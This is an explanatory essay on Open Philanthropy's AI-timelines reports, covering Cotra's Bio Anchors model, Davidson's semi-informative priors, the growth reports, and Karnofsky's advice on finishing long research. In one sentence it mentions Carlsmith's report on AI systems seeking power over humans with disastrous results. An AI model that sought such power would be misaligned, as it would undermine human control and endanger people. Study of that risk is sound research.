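# Lessons from Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations on AI timelines

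## What the investigations were and why a grantmaker wrote them

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in the United States, published five long reports on whether and when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its staff called this kind of work a worldview investigation, meaning a thorough report that gives a tentative, quantitative best guess on a large question that affects a funder's strategy. Open Philanthropy produced the reports because it expected to give away billions of dollars, and the right way to divide the money depended in part on how soon such AI might arrive.

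Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). All five reports appeared before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and the couple had committed to spending most of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving 2025).

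### Three ways to spend the money

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that comparisons between charitable causes often depend on questions nobody can settle. For example, some people think a chicken has essentially no moral significance compared with a human, while others would give it 1-10% as much as a human, or more. He used "worldview" to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving.

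Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined in 2016, described the three most important worldviews in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. In the first, a funder should help people in ways that most donors would recognise as charity, choosing causes by careful arithmetic. The second includes animals. Farm animals are so numerous, so badly off and so cheap to help that a funder who gives them even a little moral weight ends up spending nearly everything on them. The third, longtermism, starts from the vast number of people who might live in the future, and a funder who accepts it puts nearly everything into preventing human extinction and similar disasters.

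A funder unsure which of these worldviews is right could split the money according to how plausible it finds each one. It could also try to compare how much is at stake under each and give everything to the one with the most, which by most estimates is longtermism. Cotra discussed another option, which she called a fairness agreement. In her example, three people, one for each worldview, each hold a third of the money before any of them knows the facts. They then learn that the worst threat to humanity is an asteroid with a one in ten million chance of killing everyone. The longtermist should now give money to the other two, because all three would have agreed to this beforehand in exchange for the longtermist getting more if the world had turned out to be dangerous. Cotra found the idea compelling but did not want to allocate too much of the money this way, since nobody can say what the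 three would have expected at the start.

The budget therefore depended on when powerful AI would arrive as well as on philosophy. The date affected both how much of the total should go to longtermist causes and how much of that share should go to AI. If the technology were a century away, a later generation of donors could deal with it.

### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky had introduced the term "transformative AI" (TAI) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It means AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

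- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that brings on the transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the change.

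The concept is looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system might transform the world through a few abilities while lacking many others.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change he meant. To correct them, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote a short note called *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger on these measures than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

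Cotra needed a definition that forecasters could quantify, so she defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. The world economy normally grows at 2-3% a year, which by her reckoning doubles it in 25 to 30 years. She counted AI as transformative once it was the main driver of growth ten times as fast, or 20-30% a year, which doubles the economy in roughly two and a half to four years. She admitted that the threshold was arbitrary, but chose it because she thought further speed-ups would probably follow and plans made on a human timescale would by then matter far less.

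The growth test does not quite match the original idea. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a worst-case example of transformative AI in which a few narrow systems automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an accidental war. That would be a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but it would be unlikely to produce 30% growth. Cotra's version suits a forecast of economic and scientific acceleration, but it leaves out some catastrophes that a funder might also want to prevent.

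### The claim of 2016

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust and said he was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 1%. He wrote that without this estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but it would not have ranked so high.

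He gave surveys of experts little weight. He thought the most useful was a 2014 survey in which leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all early-career AI researchers and close friends of his.

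The advisers, later joined by three other researchers, listed "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. A long and varied list would have suggested that transformative AI was far away, but theirs was not clearly long. Many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's guesses together pointed to a chance of 10% or higher. Karnofsky said his estimate could have been much lower if the list had been larger or the guesses different.

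The estimate's weakness was that nobody else could check it, even though a major priority of a very large funder rested on it at the time. Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample and that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. He also thought it would take at least six to twelve months of further work to bring his estimate below 10%.

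### From a claim to a research team

This became more pressing in 2018, when Open Philanthropy was planning how to expand its giving. It had to decide which worldviews, and which causes within them, would receive most of the new money. Staff wanted to stop deferring to the advisers and relying on Karnofsky's earlier conversations. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a given level, were "basically the most urgent question" of the empirical questions that could affect the budget.

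Open Philanthropy chose to keep more money in reserve while it looked for firmer answers. In its April 2019 annual review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new research function under Nick Beckstead, "tentatively called" worldview investigations. Its staff would identify debatable views that drove the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and produce material that outsiders could understand and criticize. His example was the 2016 view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if the work changed either Open Philanthropy's mind or the minds of people who disagreed.

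At first, Karnofsky had not decided whether the results should be written reports, recorded conversations or something produced by contractors. He hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020. The team eventually narrowed its work to the timing of transformative AI and settled on written reports.

### The reports

Five reports make up the timelines series. Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors). Joe Carlsmith, a colleague with the same research job, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and David Roodman wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists and briefly describes all but Roodman's.

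| Report | Author and date | Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Cotra, September 2020 (draft) | When could someone afford to train a transformative AI model? | Compare the computation needed, estimated partly from biology, with what a large project could buy | About 15% by 2036; median about 2050 |
| Brain Computation | Carlsmith, 2020 | How much computing power would match the human brain? | Four separate ways of estimating it | 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software |
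| Semi-Informative Priors | Davidson, 2021 | How likely is AGI by a given year? | Reason from how long people have tried, and from the record of other technologies | About 8% by 2036 |
| Explosive Growth | Davidson, 2021 | Could AI that replaces most workers make growth ten times faster? | Economic theory and the long history of growth | Plausible by 2100 |
| Human Trajectory | Roodman, 2020 | Where does the long-run history of economic growth point? | Fit a statistical model to thousands of years of world output and project it forward | Output runs off to infinity around 2047 in the median projection, a sign of instability more than a literal forecast |

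The reports take different approaches to the problem. Carlsmith's figure for the brain is a natural input to Cotra's estimate. The two growth reports bear on whether a tenfold acceleration is believable. Davidson used the year 2036 in his report on AGI so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's.

Bio Anchors was the most direct test of the 2016 claim, and its result supported that claim. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra later gave her bottom line at the time as the roughly 15% by 2036 shown in the table. In late 2020 she told 80,000 Hours that it was 12-15%, with a median between 2050 and 2060. Both figures were above Karnofsky's floor of 10%, but he had meant the floor to be conservative, and several people at Open Philanthropy privately held higher figures. Cotra's own guess before the investigation had been 20% or 25%, so the work left her somewhat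 less confident that transformative AI would come so soon. She warned readers of her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that its conclusions did not yet reflect an "institutional view".

Muehlhauser counted two other reports as worldview investigations. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about whether people will build highly capable AI systems that seek power over humans, with disastrous results. Muehlhauser's own 2017 report on consciousness is about which beings, including animals, deserve moral consideration. In early 2020 Open Philanthropy said the consciousness report was still the closest thing it had to a completed public example, and Karnofsky quoted that remark a year later in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. The report also helped persuade the organisation to extend its animal welfare grants to fish.

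The five timelines reports total about 355,000 words including appendices, or about 1,185 pages at 300 words a page. The consciousness report has about 145,000 words, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking has about 27,000.

### Muehlhauser's post of 2022

These word counts come from Muehlhauser's *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, a short post of advice for researchers that he published on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog on 12 April 2022. He defines a worldview investigation as a relatively thorough attempt either to reach an initial, all-things-considered answer to a fundamental question of AI strategy, with explicit probabilities, or to examine one consideration that should noticeably shift such an answer. His examples of suitable questions include when transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

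He thought such reports were needed because efforts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI lacked "strategic clarity", more so than efforts against biological threats. People who shared broad aims disagreed about timelines, the difficulty of the technical problems and almost everything else, so they could not tell which intermediate goals would lower the risk and which would raise it. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might make AI safer, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards.

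This kind of doubt reduces the good a funder can expect from its money, as a worked example in Open Philanthropy's essay on AI governance shows. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, so each expected unit of net benefit costs twice as much. A funder that backs long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

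Muehlhauser also defended the length of the reports. He wrote that one-off papers of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding because they cannot be thorough enough to persuade anyone or support later work. He said he learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time labour. One example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the supply chain for computer chips, where Muehlhauser could see real strategic progress only at about the eighth paper.

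A commenter on the post thought Khan's case supported the opposite conclusion, since Khan had published short pieces that others could criticise and had written the longer synthesis once the larger picture was clear. Muehlhauser conceded that progress can come in small steps, but thought it almost never does when different authors build on one another's short papers, because much of what a single author or team carries from one paper to the next is unwritten. That argument supports keeping the same people on a question for years more than it supports publishing nothing until one enormous report is ready. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, which Muehlhauser cited as an example, is about 90 pages long.

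## Turning a vague question into one that can be estimated

Open Philanthropy expected its worldview investigations to be difficult, but their first year was much harder than it had expected. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky attributed this to the questions, which drew on several academic fields but didn't fit the methods of any. For example, neuroscientists can estimate how often a synapse fires, but their field has no standard method for using that estimate to predict when an economic transformation will happen. Analysts had to learn several large literatures, knowing they would never be truly expert in any. They also had to spend a lot of time getting comments from specialists, and to keep deciding which sub-questions to study properly and which to treat superficially.

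The team started with several questions about the risks of advanced AI. As it became clear how long each would take, the team kept only the question of whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. By early 2020, it had three draft write-ups on different aspects of that question.

This was easier to answer than "when will it arrive?", and it was enough to guide grants. Cotra explained why on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. If the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI and make more specific bets, since it could probably guess which institutions would build the technology and how. If there was no plausible story in which it arrived within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would favour slower projects, such as working with high school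 students, and would talk much less about AI.

### Starting with the large question

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser advises researchers to attack the big question directly and try to reach a number, even one that is "unjustified in many ways and will be revised later". He looked for researchers who could divide a poorly defined question into its most important parts, define concepts that help with prediction, and connect each argument to evidence, though the evidence would usually be weak. They needed enough mathematics to learn a subject like growth theory fairly quickly, but they would still depend on conversations with experts.

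He also wanted them to limit the time they spent on details unlikely to change the approximate bottom line. Researchers cannot tell which details those are until they have a bottom line, so it helps to produce a rough number early.

Muehlhauser recommended two books on putting numbers on uncertain things. Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* treats any reduction in uncertainty as a measurement, so even a wide range is useful if it is narrower than your previous one. Hubbard teaches readers to break an unknown quantity into parts, to practise giving ranges that contain the truth nine times out of ten, and to work hardest on whatever most affects the decision. *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They tended to start from how often similar things had happened, then adjust for the case at hand and revise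 in small steps. Most of their questions resolved within about a year, however, and the book is sceptical of political and economic forecasts ten years out. It therefore supports these habits more than it supports any particular forecast about 2050.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra based her AI forecast on computation, which is easier to count than capabilities. She told Filan that she avoided extrapolating from what AI could do 20 years ago and what it can do now because nobody agrees on what to measure. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so advanced AI was a thousand years away. Others said that AI had solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that combining them would take only a couple of years.

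Earlier forecasters had used computation too. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted human-level AI for around 2020, when a computer that powerful would cost about $1,000. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. His mistake was to leave out the computation needed to find the right program to run on it, a search that had taken evolution a very long time. Around 2015 two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, began working out how to include that computation, and Bio Anchors grew out of their arguments.

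Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Early in 2020, while rewriting an internal draft for publication, she saw that this question had no single answer, because algorithms improve and the same result takes less computation in 2030 than in 2020. She therefore asked how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, and separately estimated how fast that amount would fall. She also estimated hardware prices and spending to work out how much computation a large project could buy. She thought the weeks she had spent worrying about this made the report stronger.

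| Input | What Cotra assumed | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed with 2020 algorithms | A probability distribution covering more than 20 powers of ten | Six comparisons with biology |
| Algorithmic progress | The amount needed halves every 3 to 3.5 years for the cheapest comparisons, up to a limit | Two studies of past progress, adjusted to be slower |
| Hardware prices | The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, with about six powers of ten still to gain this century | A compromise between Moore's law and the slower recent trend |
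| Willingness to spend | $1 billion at first, rising to 1% of GDP by about 2050 | Recent growth in training costs, and past megaprojects |

Training compute matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Cotra started from Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, which is based on a synapse firing about once a second and doing the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Neurons may do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do a great deal to change the total.

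She then assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times larger than this. It might need only a tenth of the brain's power, because it would not have to do everything a person can. But she estimated that human designs tend to be worse than evolution's by roughly a factor of a hundred. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and takes more energy to make.

The six comparisons, or anchors, give different answers to how much training such a model would need:

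- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 operations per second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations. Machine learning models need far more experience than a child to learn the same thing, so Cotra adjusted this figure upwards.
- **Neural networks.** Three of the anchors extrapolate from how training costs have grown with the size of existing models. They run from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.
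- **Genome.** The model has as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution.** Training repeats all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, going back more than a billion years to the first animals with neurons.

The three neural network anchors differ widely because of the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a model that plays the video game StarCraft may have to finish a whole game first. Partly for this reason, DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, cost about as much to train as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, despite being about 3,000 times smaller. Nobody knew whether a transformative model could learn from feedback every few seconds or would need much longer intervals.

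Cotra put most of her weight on the neural network anchors and less on the lifetime and genome anchors, because those looked too unlike existing machine learning. She also gave less weight to estimates that made transformative AI very cheap, because if it cost only $1 million, somebody would probably have built it already. Some people who expected transformative AI within five years complained that this almost ruled out their view in advance. She allowed a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough, falling to 3% by 2100.

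The four inputs combine as follows. For any year t, let S be the money a project would spend, H the number of operations a dollar buys, and A the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. If C is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, then:

P(affordable by year t) = P(C ≤ S × H × A)

Only C has a full probability distribution. Each of the others has a single forecast for each year, with cautious and aggressive alternatives. Cotra said the proper approach would have been to model their uncertainty too.

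Even an estimate of C this uncertain can help estimate dates, because the other three inputs change exponentially. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, hardware prices halve every 2.5 years and the computation needed halves every three, then over ten years the largest value of C a project can reach grows by a factor of about 16 × 16 × 10, or roughly 2,600. At that rate it takes only six decades to cover 20 powers of ten, although Cotra's limits on progress slow this growth later in the century.

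Cotra changed some of the inputs in her spreadsheet while talking to Filan. It initially gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a little above the 15% she gave elsewhere as her own view. Assuming no algorithmic progress lowered the chance to 12%, while assuming that spending doubled every year raised it to 25%. Starting at $100 billion of spending instead of $1 billion raised the chance within five years from 3% to 10%.

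*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* disputes her figures for prices, algorithms and spending, and points out that she spent relatively little time on them. That was reasonable because C was much more uncertain, but it left these three figures rough. For the limit on hardware progress, she simply assumed that the next 80 years would bring half as many powers of ten of improvement as the previous 70 or so.

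A deeper objection is that more computation might not be enough. One assumption of the model is that some amount of computation within this range would let researchers work out, within a few years, how to train a transformative system. Someone who gives that assumption a 10% chance cannot use the model to justify more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century. Cotra thought it unreasonable to be more than 50% confident that no amount in the range would be enough, because even experts have little basis for saying what would be impossible with 15 orders of magnitude more computation.

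The date when one training run becomes affordable is also only a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Several specialised systems might together transform the economy sooner, or a shortage of suitable training data might delay the transformation. In his Cold Takes essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the most informative forecast he knew of, but thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

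### A forecast from past failures

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson tries to get an answer with far fewer assumptions. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI, which by his definition must also cost no more than human labour. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

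A standard tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

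Davidson's remedy was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. Suppose it is 1/300. In the version he preferred, each year of failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing for 16 more years is then:

363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%, which matches the figure in Davidson's report.

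Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. His 11 successful examples had taken a median of 75 years, though he allowed for the list leaving out failures. He also looked at famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but thought them the least informative. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

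His central estimate was higher, at about 8%, because he measured effort by the number of researchers and the computation used to train AI, as well as by calendar years. Both were increasing quickly, so a large share of all past and future effort would fall between 2020 and 2036. Counting researchers gave 8% and counting computation gave 15%. He averaged the approaches using weights he set by intuition, including 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

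One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson accepted that research is not literally a series of independent trials. He tested some models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of those from his own model. He concluded that his choice of inputs affected the result much more than the trial structure did, although he had tested only a few alternatives.

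The method leaves out the evidence many people care about most, which is how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. It is useful as a check on people who are confident that AGI is far away. In Davidson's framework, six decades of failure are not enough to justify a probability much below 5% by 2036. To get a number that low, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. They could still defend a lower number with evidence about AI itself.

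### Whose numbers to use

Muehlhauser wanted every investigation to end in a best guess. Cotra did give one, but she told 80,000 Hours that trying to get the right number on an important question was frightening, because so much depended on how she happened to weigh the anchors in her head. She decided that her job was to lay out the arguments and build a transparent model, "not to get the ultimate right numbers." Readers could then put in their own numbers without repeating all her research.

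This approach made disagreements easier to locate. Most of the criticism Ajeya Cotra received was about the weights on the anchors, where she thought it belonged. She gave another example while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had made a version of the model that included a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate possibility. Fully accepting that possibility and changing nothing else moved the median to 2040. People who disagreed by a decade or more could now argue about whether a larger language model would be enough.

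A funder still needs someone's numbers to divide its budget. If readers supply all the important inputs themselves, they may get back roughly what they already believed. Cotra's model was most useful with her own estimates included, because readers could see what one well-informed person concluded and change the parts they doubted. Her view of her job is better as advice on how to judge a researcher's work than as a reason to leave out the final estimate.

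### One long report or several short papers

Muehlhauser's preference for long efforts also affects how to divide a question. The commenter who cited Saif Khan's semiconductor papers against him added that most fields progress through narrow papers, which the research community gradually combines into a larger picture. An author who publishes this way can wait to see which ideas hold up before deciding whether to write a long report.

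Muehlhauser replied by discussing the unwritten knowledge that separate authors lack, but he did not answer the point about early criticism. He does advise researchers in his post to share rough drafts, which brings some of the same benefit in private.

Bio Anchors gives each side some support. Cotra knew of only two sources on the speed of algorithmic progress, a 2013 report by the researcher Katja Grace and a 2020 OpenAI blog post, and she based that part of her model on them. She took the recent trend in spending from another OpenAI post. Her long report therefore relied partly on short work by other people. But none of those pieces included an estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, and it took one person working on the whole question to turn them into a forecast.

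## How long the reports took, and how to finish one

The timelines reports took a little longer than Open Philanthropy planned. The team fell further short on how many questions it could cover and how many people it could find to work on them. Readers can compare each year's plan with the result in the organisation's annual reviews.

| Review | Plan | Result by the next review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Fairly thorough write-ups on one or two key beliefs by 2020, and a plan for enlarging the team | Three late drafts, all on one belief, and one new hire |
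| Spring 2020 | Finish the three drafts | Three public reports on transformative AI, plus Roodman's on economic growth |
| April 2021 | At least two more reports on transformative AI | Davidson's report on explosive growth and Carlsmith's draft on power-seeking AI |
| May 2022 | No stated target | Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI would improve as it neared and passed human ability |

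The 2019 plan did not require the write-ups to be ready for the public, so by early 2020 the team had arguably come close to meeting it. The team had made much less progress on growing. Its one new hire was Davidson, and Karnofsky called this "a very hard area to hire for". Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, by then his co-chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that the team had met its target for 2021.

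A year later, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* no longer gave worldview investigations their own section and listed the takeoff report among other research. The budget question that had prompted the work was still open. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would spend 2023 reconsidering how to divide its money between longtermism and its other giving, partly because its assets had lost almost half their value in 2022.

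Carlsmith, who joined at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team, remembered an early summary of the ideas it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team worked mostly on "soon" at first and returned to the rest over the following years. Its members left in 2025. According to Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Davidson went to the research organisation Forethought early that year, and another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, went to Redwood Research in the summer. Carlsmith himself left in the autumn to join the AI company Anthropic. Management had not decided to close the team, but it had never grown large enough to survive a few departures, and it wound down.

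### Why Cotra's report ran over

Cotra had expected to write a fairly simple evaluation of the technical advisers' arguments. She told 80,000 Hours that she had an internal draft by November 2019. In January 2020 she began revising it for publication and gave herself until 9 March to finish writing. She spent most of January and half of February worrying about how to frame the model, which left about three weeks for everything else. She posted the report in September, six months after her deadline.

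One reason the reports took so long was that nobody could tell Cotra when one was finished. Established academic fields teach newcomers what counts as a publishable piece of work, sometimes called a "publon", but worldview investigations had no such standard. There was almost always more research to do than the author had expected. Cotra did not regret most of the extra work, so she did not think setting a fixed time budget at the start was the answer. But she spent a lot of time on some detours and learned very little from them.

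Another cause was what she called defensive writing. She knew machine learning experts would read the report and wanted to show them that she understood their subject. She would write ten reasonable pages introducing machine learning theory, when the important question was the effective horizon length, a messy subject that no textbook covered. She also wanted to spend more time on hardware prices, where she could write things that "didn't sound stupid", although the computation needed for training mattered far more. She had to keep stopping herself from diluting her speculative claims with well-established facts.

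Cotra also admitted to "a lot of physics envy", meaning that she wanted her subject to be as exact as physics. She had hoped to give proper justifications for claims that people had previously stated as intuitions. She managed this for some and gave up on others.

The work was also stressful. Cotra had enjoyed the early months, when she was finding problems in the advisers' arguments and writing mainly for herself and Karnofsky. She found it much less rewarding to start from a blank page and explain everything to strangers. She also felt responsible for the final number, since nobody else was contributing estimates. GiveWell had a better arrangement for its charity recommendations. About ten researchers would argue over the difficult inputs, then publish a spreadsheet with a column for each person. At Open Philanthropy, only three or four of about 45 staff had thought much about AI timelines,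 and perhaps two had done so in depth.

This isolation continued after a report was finished. Cotra said staff often found that few colleagues besides their manager and a small group of decision makers read the reports they had worked hard on. Carlsmith recalled an early meeting where staff accepted that most of their potential audience wouldn't read the reports closely either, but wanted anyone who distrusted Open Philanthropy to be able to check its reasoning. That is a good reason to publish a long report, but it doesn't give the writer anyone to talk to while working on it.

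### Forty-eight websites

Karnofsky had run into similar trouble long before the AI reports. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he calls a problem "wicked" when it has no clear goal and no clear sign of when you have solved it. His example is from 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld had just founded GiveWell. He reconstructed it from memory much later and warns that it is probably not literally accurate.

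GiveWell had emailed 107 charities, received 59 replies and picked a winner from 12 finalists. Karnofsky only had to write a page explaining what the recommendation meant. He first wrote that GiveWell looked for the charity that saved the most lives per dollar. But the winner, Population Services International, had supplied only its own internal reports as evidence, and it probably wasn't the most cost-effective charity GiveWell had looked at. In his next version, he admitted that GiveWell had chosen arbitrarily among charities that happened to answer an email. This was accurate, but he could not see why anyone would want to read it.

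He then found a claim in between, that GiveWell's top charities were the ones with verifiable, demonstrated impact. That claim would be wrong if any of the 48 charities that had not replied had good evidence on its website, so he decided to check them all. He checked six in the first hour and forecast that all 48 would take eight hours.

Then he came to a water charity with a map of its wells and references to academic research. He started reading about wells, iron supplements and community health workers. Two weeks later he had checked only ten more charities, which brought him to 16, a third of the list. He decided to work faster and finish within a week, but by the end of it he was only 60% of the way through. At that rate the full list would take five weeks, or about 25 working days instead of one.

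The first six websites had misled him because they contained nothing worth reading, and he could have avoided the whole exercise. Looking back, he thought he had been trying to prove points he only needed to sidestep, and that rephrasing a sentence can sometimes save weeks of work.

One commenter on the essay raised the objection, without fully endorsing it, that choosing charities isn't a wicked problem. You could read the existing research on global health, use quick rules to find the best treatments, and look for charities that provide them. The commenter believed that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, had reached one of GiveWell's main recommendations much faster this way.

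Karnofsky replied that Giving What We Can had probably based that recommendation on GiveWell's work. He accepted that a much quicker approach often gets you part of the way, and thought Giving What We Can had independently found another good charity before GiveWell did. But he thought the details mattered more as the amount of money grew, partly because charities can more easily game a quick method.

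The objection is weaker for AI timelines, as the commenter suggested, because there is no comparable body of research to consult. Even so, Open Philanthropy already had a quick answer in Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, and the long investigation did much more to make that estimate easier for other people to check than to change it.

### A procedure for finishing

Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, argues that these projects are especially hard on conscientious people, who try to do everything properly and on time. His advice can serve as a procedure:

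1. Outline the whole argument as soon as you start learning about the topic. Write down each step, the kind of evidence you expect to use for it, and the conclusion. Then ask someone whether they would find the report valuable if every step held up.
2. Change the claim when you cannot defend it. "These are the best charities" can become "these are the best charities by the following imperfect criteria".
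3. Keep re-estimating the finishing date from your actual pace. People often research the first two or three sub-questions very thoroughly without noticing that doing the same for the rest would take years.
4. Write a short version of a difficult point now instead of leaving "[to do]". Karnofsky credits this tip to Cotra. A gap makes it harder to see how much work remains, and you may find out later that you cannot make the point at all, after other parts have come to depend on it.
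5. Put unresolved questions in a list at the end. When GiveWell staff wondered whether paying for bednets caused governments to spend less, Karnofsky would ask if they wanted to spend another 100 hours on it or write down a best guess in a few sentences and move on.
6. Check in often with someone who has done similar work, even if only to say that you dread the next section. Hassenfeld always wanted to be much less thorough than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky thinks he ended up about three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had first intended.
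7. Treat the first deadline as a date for setting a better one. If you have answered a third of your sub-questions by 1 July and the rest would take until September, you can decide then what to cut.

The last step came from a missed deadline. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were determined to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. They worked all night and cut a great deal of planned material, but they published the first cause's recommendations on 6 December and the last three in around May. Karnofsky said this was because they'd had no idea how much work was left. He now advises people to aim for some progress on 95% of days instead of trying to make up lost time with a heroic effort.

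These steps work best together. After two weeks on the charity websites, Karnofsky noticed that he was heading for a six-week detour, but he responded by working harder when he should have changed the claim.

Early pace can also lead you to overestimate how long a report will take. Karnofsky says he often spends seven hours getting through the first page of a 15-page document, much of it failing to write anything, and then writes the other 14 pages in four hours. Extrapolating from the first page would give 105 hours instead of 11. Pace gives a useful estimate only after you have done a representative sample of the easy and hard parts.

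Following the procedure too strictly could also make a report worse. A quick patch in January 2020 would have saved Cotra weeks of worry about how to frame her model, but it might have left a real flaw in place. She thought that at other times she should have written that an idea was vague and carried on, and she found it very hard to know which situation she was in. Regular check-ins seem the best protection, because another person can judge whether a problem affects the conclusion.

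Karnofsky meant this advice for people who are already careful. He thinks most people who write about important questions have the opposite problem and publish a belief with some evidence they have barely examined, and he would give them very different tips.

### How much rigour is enough

A researcher who skips steps needs a way to know when the result is good enough. Karnofsky asks how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is significantly wrong in a particular direction, or much less robust than the author claimed. His test has three versions. A-hardness is the fewest hours that anyone in the world would need. B-hardness is the fewest that any reasonably accessible person would need, including experts. C-hardness is the number that a smart critic would need if they worked alone and knew little about the topic.

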